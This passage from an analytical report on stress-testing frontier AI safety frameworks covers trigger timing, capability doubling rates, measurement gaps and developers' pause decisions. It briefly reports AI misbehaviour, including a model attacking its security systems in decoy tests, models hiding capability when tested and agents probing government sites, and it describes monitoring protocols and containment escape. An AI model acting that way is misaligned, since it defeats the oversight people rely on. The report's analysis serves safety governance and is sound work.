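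A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet this threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from more recent flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then found that Astra could break into a well-protected web browser and operating system through previously unknown flaws.

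The designation required safeguards against two dangers. One is that malicious people use the model, and the other is that the model takes harmful actions nobody authorized. The second danger exists inside the company as well, so OpenAI needed protections during development and before release:

- For misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.
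- For unauthorized actions, it strengthened alignment training, isolated the systems where it trains and tests models, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI checked the second group partly with decoys, tests that gave a model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

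Astra's safeguards were late in the sense used here. OpenAI was still building them on August 7, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The pause was only partial, since smaller runs continued under stricter controls. A simulation that allows only a full pause or none would misrepresent it.

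It is less clear whether the alarm was late. OpenAI attributes its firmer September judgment to more evidence and further evaluations, so the model may already have had the capability on August 7 or earlier. If it did, any earlier use without the stricter controls was a joint failure by the definition above, even though OpenAI has reported no harm from Astra.

Under the timing rule, a developer that acts only on a confirmed result has to add the time for confirmation to E. OpenAI acted on the unconfirmed result, which saved it the 25 days between the two announcements. This is limited evidence of how well the method works, though, because the incident at Hugging Face had already given the company a strong reason to be careful.

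### When the trigger fires too early

Acting on a suspicion also means that some alarms will turn out to be unnecessary. An alarm is too early if the developer holds back or restricts a model that is still well below the danger level. Tests that overstate a model's ability cause early alarms because they make G negative and lengthen the window, and a very low trigger also causes them.

The loss depends on what the framework requires when the trigger fires. If the developer must hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, it may delay a harmless model by up to S months. If it must also keep the safeguards running from then on, it pays for them for W − E − S months before it needs them, assuming the worst-case test date and W > E + S. That period grows with the doubling time, so a trigger that gives too little warning when progress is fast can be the most wasteful when progress is slow.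 If progress stalls below the danger level, the developer pays for safeguards it never needs.

Astra gives some idea of the burden. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring increases the computing power used by the work it monitors by about 20 percent, though this varies widely between tasks. On August 18, a significant number of research projects were still on hold. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work after release, including by people defending systems against attack. If further tests had shown that Astra was below the Critical level, most of the delay would have provided only reassurance.

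An early alarm can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives defenders a temporary advantage, which they should use to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. An alarm that kept a harmless model from defenders would use up part of that time. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right, and a stress test can include it by counting the months in which defenders go without a model that was safe to give them.

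OpenAI's new monitoring procedure shows how a developer can deliberately choose between the two errors. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are supposed to stop the work, even if they are still unsure whether the problem is real. The amount of needless disruption depends mainly on how many harmless alerts staff fail to clear in that time.

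## Arrival paths and capability mixes

So far the doubling time and the measurement gap have each been a fixed number. A stress test has to let both vary, and let growth speed up, stall or jump. How widely the two numbers should vary depends on what evaluators have managed to measure.

### What doubles, and how fast

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes half the time.

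METR's first plot, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that pace, the horizon would rise about 2.6-fold, or 1.4 doublings, between tests five months apart. The example framework's trigger is two doublings below the danger level, so it would give 7.2 months of warning, but the safeguards take nine months.

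The November update added much longer tasks to the original suite, and open-ended ones that no program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

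METR acknowledges that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, because few people have worked through tasks that long, and that the suite has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them.

The doubling time also depends on the period an analyst chooses. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is shorter than the 3.6 months (about 110 days) that METR reported ten months later.

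Other choices in the analysis matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

The length of tasks a model can complete does not measure its dangerous capabilities. A model might finish a week of programming and know little about pathogens, or give a would-be attacker decisive advice in a few minutes. Each doubling of task length also does not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much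 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so this problem is less of a concern for current models.

An analyst who borrows METR's doubling time for a dangerous capability should therefore add an uncertain conversion factor. If skill at coaching a weapon-maker doubles half as often as the software horizon, its doubling time is 7.2 months, and the example framework has 14.4 months of warning instead of 7.2.

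### Four paths to the danger level

The number of doublings between today's models and the danger level represents when a dangerous capability arrives. A rule for the month in which a model has gained n doublings represents how fast capabilities grow. The table gives four such rules. Its example uses a current doubling time, D, of six months, with the trigger four doublings away and the danger level six doublings away.

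| Path | Month in which the model has gained n doublings | Warning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | n × D | 12 months |
| Acceleration: each doubling takes r times as long as the one before | D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) | 7.5 months if r = 0.9 |
| Plateau: growth stops after C doublings | n × D up to C; never beyond it | 12 months if C is 6 or more; otherwise the danger never arrives |
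| Jump: J extra doublings arrive at once in month T | n × D up to month T; after that, the later of T and (n − J) × D | 6 months if J = 1 and T = 27 |

**Steady growth** needs only a range for the doubling time. METR's estimates run from 89 to 196 days (about 3 to 6.5 months). A range of 2 to 12 months also covers faster growth and capabilities that grow more slowly than software skill.

**Acceleration** could happen because AI is now speeding up AI research. The closest outside look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If the doubling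 time was six months before, it would now be between 2 and 4.6 months. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Growth can be faster than it used to be without each doubling being shorter than the last. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Together with METR's 110 days for late 2026, this implies that each doubling is roughly 10 percent shorter than the last, or r = 0.9. The 89-day figure from January doesn't fit this pattern and is just as consistent with a single change of pace around 2024. A range for r of 0.85 to 1.1 covers both readings, with values above 1 describing a gradual slowdown. An analyst also has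 to set a minimum doubling time, because with r = 0.9 and a first doubling of six months, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in the first 60 months, which no supply of chips would allow.

There is currently little sign of a **plateau**. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which would hold back progress unless AI's own research makes up for it. A test without plateaus would miss the cost of safeguards that a developer builds and never needs.

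A **jump** shortens the warning only if it ends above the trigger. A jump that stays below the trigger makes the danger arrive sooner but leaves the warning unchanged. One that falls entirely between the trigger and the danger level removes J × D months of warning, and one that goes from below the trigger to the danger level removes all of it.

By August 2025, Greenblatt had seen no very large jumps in capability, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Claude Opus 4.6 later followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months, with a time horizon of about twelve hours, up from about five. That is 1.3 doublings, of which a steady doubling time of 3.6 months explains 0.7. The remaining 0.6 might be a jump or noise, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

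It is hard to tell a jump from acceleration even afterwards. The forum commenter dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models fits METR's Anthropic data well, provided growth also became 1.63 times as fast. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone. The distinction matters to a developer because acceleration shortens every later warning, while a jump that has already happened doesn't further reduce the time to prepare the next safeguard.

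Better tools around an existing model can also cause a jump in capability, and then there may be no new model to test. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reports that Anthropic's first policy called for an evaluation at every fourfold increase in computing power. A schedule tied only to computing power wouldn't trigger a test when someone connects last year's model to better software. A simulation should let such a jump raise capability without prompting a test.

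### What the record of forecasts implies

Surveys are a poor guide to how far away advanced AI is. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues point out that one survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Wording the same definition differently can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimize around. For a stress test, this means treating a forecast as one value within a range.

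Past predictions also show that the range should extend further toward faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

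Todd expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. They reached 94 percent by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts that could be scored, two missed because progress was faster than his stated interval allowed. He thinks he erred by placing his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one, when progress stayed on the new one.

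*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar mistake. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months, the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 had reached half her median, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, found that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65 percent of the forecast pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75 percent. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

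These forecasting errors give a rough way to set a range of arrival dates. The FrontierMath result took a little over a year when Todd had expected four or five, an error of about fourfold, and the company leaders' forecasts were too fast by up to threefold. A developer that expects the danger level in 12 months could therefore test arrivals from 3 to 36 months. One benchmark is weak evidence for the lower end, especially since AI companies have concentrated on mathematics, but most of the errors were in that direction, and a range extended only toward later dates would repeat them.

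### How far tests lag behind the model

Analysts can estimate the measurement gap in doublings from several comparisons published by METR and its critics. In the table, positive numbers mean the first measurement understated the model's capability, and negative numbers mean it overstated it.

| Comparison | Reported difference | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on the same tasks with different testing software | 6.0 or 9.2 minutes | 0.6 |
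| o3, likewise | 78 or 94 minutes | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 on METR's old and new task suites | 138 or 214 minutes | 0.6 |
| Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks | Horizons rise 28 to 47 percent | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A systematic error in the human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| Opus 4.6, central estimate and top of its interval | 12 or 66 hours | 2.5 |
| Extrapolated horizon and real work inside OpenAI and Google | 33 and 41 times shorter | −5.0 to −5.4 |

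The first two rows concern weak elicitation and show how much scores depend on the software around the model. METR ran five models in both its old and new testing systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one. METR is a competent evaluator and built or chose both systems, so the difference may understate how much a determined outsider with months to spare could add.

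Saturated tests cause a larger problem, because when a model can do nearly everything in the suite, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. Cotra describes METR's suite as nearly saturated by the time of Opus 4.6. The top of the interval is 2.5 doublings above the central estimate, which is more than the distance between the trigger and the danger level in the example. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Harder tasks help, but they take people longer to complete, which is partly why METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks as of January.

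The effect of a model recognizing tests is the hardest to quantify. An evaluator can rerun a model with better software and measure the difference, but a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test may also do so in the rerun. An analyst can divide the futures into those where the model cannot recognize tests and those where it hides the capability entirely, rather than invent a typical size for the effect.

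The last row of the table points the other way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80 percent success rate, he puts the real task length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from a general capability index, not with METR's direct measurements, so part of the difference may come from the extrapolation. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

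For misuse, dangerous capabilities are probably not five doublings further away than the tests suggest, because an attacker can keep trying, while an employer wants the work done properly at the first attempt. If a model succeeds one time in ten, twenty independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one success, though the attacker has to be able to recognize it. A failed attempt at making a weapon costs more than a failed attempt at breaking into a computer, so the gap between test results and capability in real use may well differ by domain. A range from −2 to 2.5 doublings would include some overstatement by the tests and the worst of the saturation problem, and separate futures can cover a model that hides its ability.

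### Several capabilities at once

Frameworks usually set separate triggers for biology, cybersecurity, autonomous action and AI research. A simulation that draws an independent arrival date for each capability would understate how often several arrive together, because a better training method or more computing power tends to improve all of them. Giving them all the same date would overstate it.

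One compromise, based on the formula for steady growth, is to give every domain in a given future the same doubling time D but its own distance to the danger level, measured in doublings. The arrival month is the product of the two. Suppose D is 3 months in half of the futures and 6 in the other half, and each domain is independently 4 or 8 doublings away with equal probability. A domain then reaches its danger level in month 12 only if D is 3 months and the distance is 4 doublings, which happens in a quarter of futures.

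Two domains both arrive that early only if growth is fast (probability one half) and both distances are short (one quarter), which happens in one future in eight. If arrivals were independent, it would happen in one in sixteen. All four domains arrive early in 1 future in 32, compared with 1 in 256 if arrivals were independent, so the shared pace of growth makes this outcome eight times as common. It also lowers the share of futures with at least one early arrival from 68 percent to 47 percent. Because early arrivals cluster, a security team that could deal with one new danger at a time may face four at once.

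On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between two arrival dates equals the variance of the shared factor divided by the total variance. In this example the two factors have equal variance, so the correlation is 0.5. If every domain always had the same distance, the correlation would be 1.

Nobody knows the true figure, but there is reason to expect domains to progress at different rates. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by reward on a large scale. A program can often check whether a cyberattack worked, but it can't easily check whether someone has produced a pathogen or whether a research direction was a good choice. Cyber skill may therefore follow the fast software trend while the others lag. A more realistic model would also give each domain its own doubling time,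 partly tied to the shared one.

Some combinations are also more dangerous than their parts. A developer that builds a biology-capable model relies on security to keep thieves from stealing the weights. Suppose the biology trigger is two doublings away and the danger level four, with a doubling time of six months. The trigger fires in month 12, the safeguards are ready in month 21, and the model reaches the danger level in month 24, so the biology rule works. But suppose also that attackers can use models as good as the best, and that the developer's security can withstand AI tools up to three doublings better than today's. Attackers can then defeat the security from month 18. If the cybersecurity trigger is four doublings away and its danger level six, the trigger fires only in month 24, a year before models reach that danger level. Both rules appear to work, yet from month 24 thieves can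 steal a model that could help them make a biological weapon.

A program can represent this by making a safeguard adequate only up to a certain level of cyber capability, including that of models from other companies. Cyber skill can also strengthen the defense, so that level should rise in some futures. The program also needs links for other mixes. Skill at AI research shortens the doubling time in every domain, and autonomy combined with cyber skill lets a model get past its own containment without a human attacker. Kasirzadeh points out that several models that are each below the danger level might exceed it together, because an adversary can combine them. A framework that tests one model at a time has no trigger for such combinations.

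### Are the ranges arbitrary?

The share of failures depends on the ranges the analyst chose, but the point at which a framework begins to fail does not. For the example framework, with perfect and continuous testing, that point is a doubling time of four and a half months. An analyst who tries only doubling times of 5 to 12 months will find no failures, but anyone who widens the range until the conclusion changes will find the same limit.

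The same analysis applies to the measurement gap. At a doubling time of six months, the framework tolerates a gap of half a doubling, slightly less than the difference that testing software alone made for GPT-4o. At 12 months, it tolerates 1.25 doublings. A defender of the framework now has to make a specific claim, such as that the dangerous capability grows much more slowly than the software skill METR measures. That could well be right for biology, and evidence can bear on it.

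Widening the numerical ranges still requires some judgment. Almost any framework would fail if the doubling time were one month, so a limit matters only if it lies near values that people have reason to take seriously. The limit of four and a half months does, since METR's latest estimate is already below it. Widening the ranges also does not add anything the analyst left out of the program, such as a jump or the theft of the biology model.

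## What developers and rivals do when a threshold is near

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the example framework's safeguards would be 1.8 months late. A program that only follows the framework's text will have the developer wait out that delay in every simulated future. A real company decides under pressure from customers, investors and rivals, so the program also needs rules for what people do when waiting becomes expensive. There is little evidence to base such rules on, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had to make such decisions between 2024 and 2026.

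### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. A footnote allowed exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, describes how the footnote changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was racing toward an imminent catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The commitment to pause therefore depended on rivals' actions well before any rival tested it.

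On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 without the promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as securing model weights against theft by governments. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps this division. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Under these, the company aims to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Williams and Freund add that it would also adopt stronger measures if it had a clear lead, and would try to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better at a similar cost.

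If a rival plainly has no safeguards, the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy could lead to the same conduct. They differ most when nobody knows what the rival is doing, because Anthropic used to need a reason to lower its safeguards and now has to raise them only if it has evidence about others.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Governments had acted slowly, and one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it also could not conclude from those tests that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses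 while others go on without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who had doubted in his 2024 primer that voluntary commitments would hold in the long run, led the rewriting. Williams and Freund report that he acknowledges the biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause. He defends the change by stressing how much effort the existing protections took, and by arguing that the highest security standards are not yet possible and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. Anthropic also argues that the old rule gave it a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

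Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its promise to pause. Breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to others. A report that admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will use the change as an excuse. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was binding. Williams and Freund still came to a fairly positive view of the new version, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep.

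### Changes that alter the warning

Less noticeable revisions also matter because they change the quantities in the warning formula. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's version history that it once completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests that might understate a model's ability. This motive is reasonable, since better tests shrink the measurement gap. But at a doubling time of six months, testing every three months gives the example framework just enough time, while testing every six months could leave its safeguards up to three months late.

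The same review found that Anthropic's tests in one area did not establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in its policy, because its techniques could not confidently predict one. An analyst should therefore treat the distance between the trigger and the danger level as partly uncertain, even though the developer nominally chooses it.

A developer can also redefine a threshold as its models approach it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The timing does not show why Anthropic made the change, and the company published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 even though its policy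 did not require one. Whatever the motive, a simulated developer that raises its threshold by one doubling while the danger level stays the same loses one doubling time of warning.

The new threshold may already be close. Version 3.4 sets it at a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR's October estimate for Anthropic also centers on a doubling, although METR's baseline may differ from the policy's. A simulation needs a rule for estimates like this, whose uncertainty range includes values above and below the threshold. For biology, Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards without waiting for certainty, but it had found them affordable.

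### Pauses in practice

OpenAI paused part of its training in August over Astra's cyber abilities. On September 20, 2026, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. During this pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was close to release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorized behavior.

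Anthropic also held a model back, although it no longer had a promise to do so. Version 3.1 of the policy had stated that the company remained free to pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company postponed a release by six weeks because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It also limited employees' use of the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Whether a developer has made a written promise is therefore a poor predictor of its conduct.

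These events show that companies will accept delays of days or weeks, but no company in them waited the several months that the example framework would require if capability doubled every two months. The events also came during a period of incidents, resignations and public alarm. Beaumont's report appeared the day before AI executives were due to meet the president in Washington. A company might be less willing to wait in a quieter year, or when only its own staff knew about the problem.

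Both companies would like their rivals to slow down with them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared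 rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost."

The table turns the recorded events into entries for a program.

| Recorded behavior | Source | Entry in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Making stronger safeguards depend on rivals | Williams and Freund | Waiting depends on the developer's lead and on whether rivals wait |
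| Testing less often | Anthropic | The interval between tests (E) rises from 3 to 6 months |
| Redefining a threshold as it approaches | Williams and Freund | The distance from trigger to danger level (B) can change during a run |
| Acting on an ambiguous result | Anthropic | The alarm needs no time for confirmation if the safeguards are cheap |
| Pausing for a short time after an incident | KQED | A maximum length of pause, which rises after an incident |
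| Restricting staff use without ending it | CyberScoop | Partial exposure instead of all or none |
| Proposing shared limits | Constantin | All developers wait together from some month on, or never do |

### Three ways to simulate the decision

The simplest method is a fixed switch. In each future, the developer either waits for its safeguards or goes ahead, and the analyst runs both cases. With perfect, continuous testing and doubling times between 2 and 12 months, the example framework's safeguards are late in a quarter of futures. All of these become joint failures if the developer goes ahead, and none do if it waits. The analyst adds only one assumption and makes no claim about motives. But the switch treats every pause alike. The developer has to wait six days if capability doubles every 4.4 months, and five months if it doubles every two months. A company that would accept the first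 delay might well refuse the second.

Setting a maximum pause is a small improvement. A developer that would wait at most six weeks, the length of Anthropic's initial delay, avoids failure only if the doubling time is at least 3.8 months. METR's latest figure is slightly below that.

A rule that responds to the rival's position explains why the maximum might vary. Suppose the nearest rival is K doublings behind, so that the developer's lead is K × D months, and the developer will wait as long as the pause does not use up its lead. The pause it needs is 9 − 2D months. It therefore waits if

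9 − 2D ≤ K × D, which means D ≥ 9 / (2 + K)

With no lead, the limit is 4.5 months, as before. It falls to 3.6 months with a lead of half a doubling and to 3 months with a lead of a full doubling. A lead measured in doublings thus protects the framework in the same way as lowering the trigger by that much.

This rule needs more assumptions than the switch. An analyst has to estimate how far behind the rival is, how accurately the developer knows this, and how much of its lead the developer would give up. A company willing to give up only half of a one-doubling lead is in the same position as one willing to give up all of a lead half that size. The analyst also has to decide whether rivals pause too, which would preserve the lead. The competitor commitments in Anthropic's policy resemble this rule, since they depend on a clear lead or on similar conduct by others. If a developer thinks its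 rival is closer than it is, it will go ahead in futures where its lead was large enough to wait.

In the most ambitious method, each company chooses its best response to the others. For example, two developers both have late safeguards. If one goes ahead while the other waits, it gains business worth 3 units a week and its rival loses 3. Each company that goes ahead also causes expected harm of 2 units a week to itself and 2 to its rival. These are the weekly results for the first company.

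| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −5 |
| Company goes ahead | 1 | −4 |

Each company does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. So both go ahead and lose 4 units a week, although they would have lost nothing if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the collective action problem that Anthropic describes.

In this game, a penalty of more than 1 unit a week for going ahead would make waiting the better choice for both companies. A company can also promise to wait only while its rival does. If it notices a breach at once, the rival gets 0 by waiting and −4 by going ahead, so it will wait. If it takes time to notice, the rival gains 1 unit a week until then and loses 4 a week afterwards. The rival therefore benefits from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than 80 percent of the pause, which is almost five weeks of a six-week pause.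 If nobody checks whether companies keep to a shared limit, cheating would stay hidden for the whole pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks companies also benefit from being careful. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. In the game, a reputation worth more than 1 unit a week would have the same effect as the penalty. Amodei concedes that this influence is strongest for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad bargain. In his view, Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and a company can influence its rivals from second place without speeding up the race as much.

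Modeling companies as strategic agents requires many assumptions. The analyst must specify each company's payoffs, its beliefs about the others, when it learns of their moves, and how it chooses. The results can also depend on a number that nobody can measure, such as the size of the harm. If both companies put the harm at 4 units instead of 2, both wait, even without penalties or promises. It makes sense to run the switch first, then the lead rule, and to add strategic agents only when the question is whether a clause in the framework would change what rivals do.

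### When the framework changes the speed

A strict trigger can change how a developer works, so the framework can affect the developer's speed. The analysis so far has left out this effect, because the analyst drew each future's doubling time in advance.

If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the developer moves its trigger from two doublings below the danger level to three, the warning rises from 7.2 to 10.8 months. Safeguards that take nine months would then be ready 1.8 months early instead of 1.8 months late. But they would be late again if the developer responded to the new rule in a way that shortened its doubling time by more than a sixth, to under three months. Even at 3.6 months, they would be late if staff, knowing how much the developer would lose by declaring the trigger reached, interpreted ambiguous tests in a way that understated capability by more than half a doubling. An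 analyst who held the doubling time and the interpretation of tests fixed would report that the stricter trigger had solved the problem.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects this kind of response to OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of writing. Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction error but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on prediction error would have stopped the weaker model first.

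Kaplan argues that companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behavior. According to Anthropic, flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A company could also easily make its prediction score look worse without weakening the model. He therefore wants developers to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His company, Anthropic, is a competitor and relies heavily on reinforcement learning, but his figures show that prediction scores and overall capability can rank models differently.

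Feedback can also slow progress. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out two and a half months apart. If every generation took two weeks longer, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.3, and the example framework would give 1.3 months more warning. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies work on several models at once.

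Anthropic's case against pausing alone is also a claim about feedback. Suppose capability doubles every three months, a developer needs a three-month pause to build safeguards, and a rival with no safeguards is one doubling behind. If the developer goes ahead, its dangerous model will be in use without adequate safeguards for three months. If it pauses, it avoids this, and the rival reaches the same capability as the pause ends. Measured in months of unsafe use, the pause does net harm only if it speeds up the rival by more than three months, which is hard to imagine. If each month of the rival's unsafe model is three times as dangerous, a speedup of more than one month is enough for the pause to do net harm. Anthropic's stronger point is that a developer that falls behind may do less safety research. In a simulation, this would lengthen the time needed to build safeguards at every later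 threshold.

An analyst can sample the strength of such responses instead of assuming a single value. Each future then has an underlying doubling time and a number for how much that time changes with each doubling of strictness. The range for this number should include zero and both negative and positive values, since rivals might copy a cautious developer or rush to overtake it. The analyst should test every version of the framework on the same futures, so that any difference between the results comes from the framework and the responses to it.

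### What the developer does not control

A pause protects people from a model only while the developer has the only copy. If thieves take the weights during the pause, a future that the program recorded as a harmless delay becomes a failure. The program therefore has to check for theft in every month after the weights exist, even if no one is using the model.

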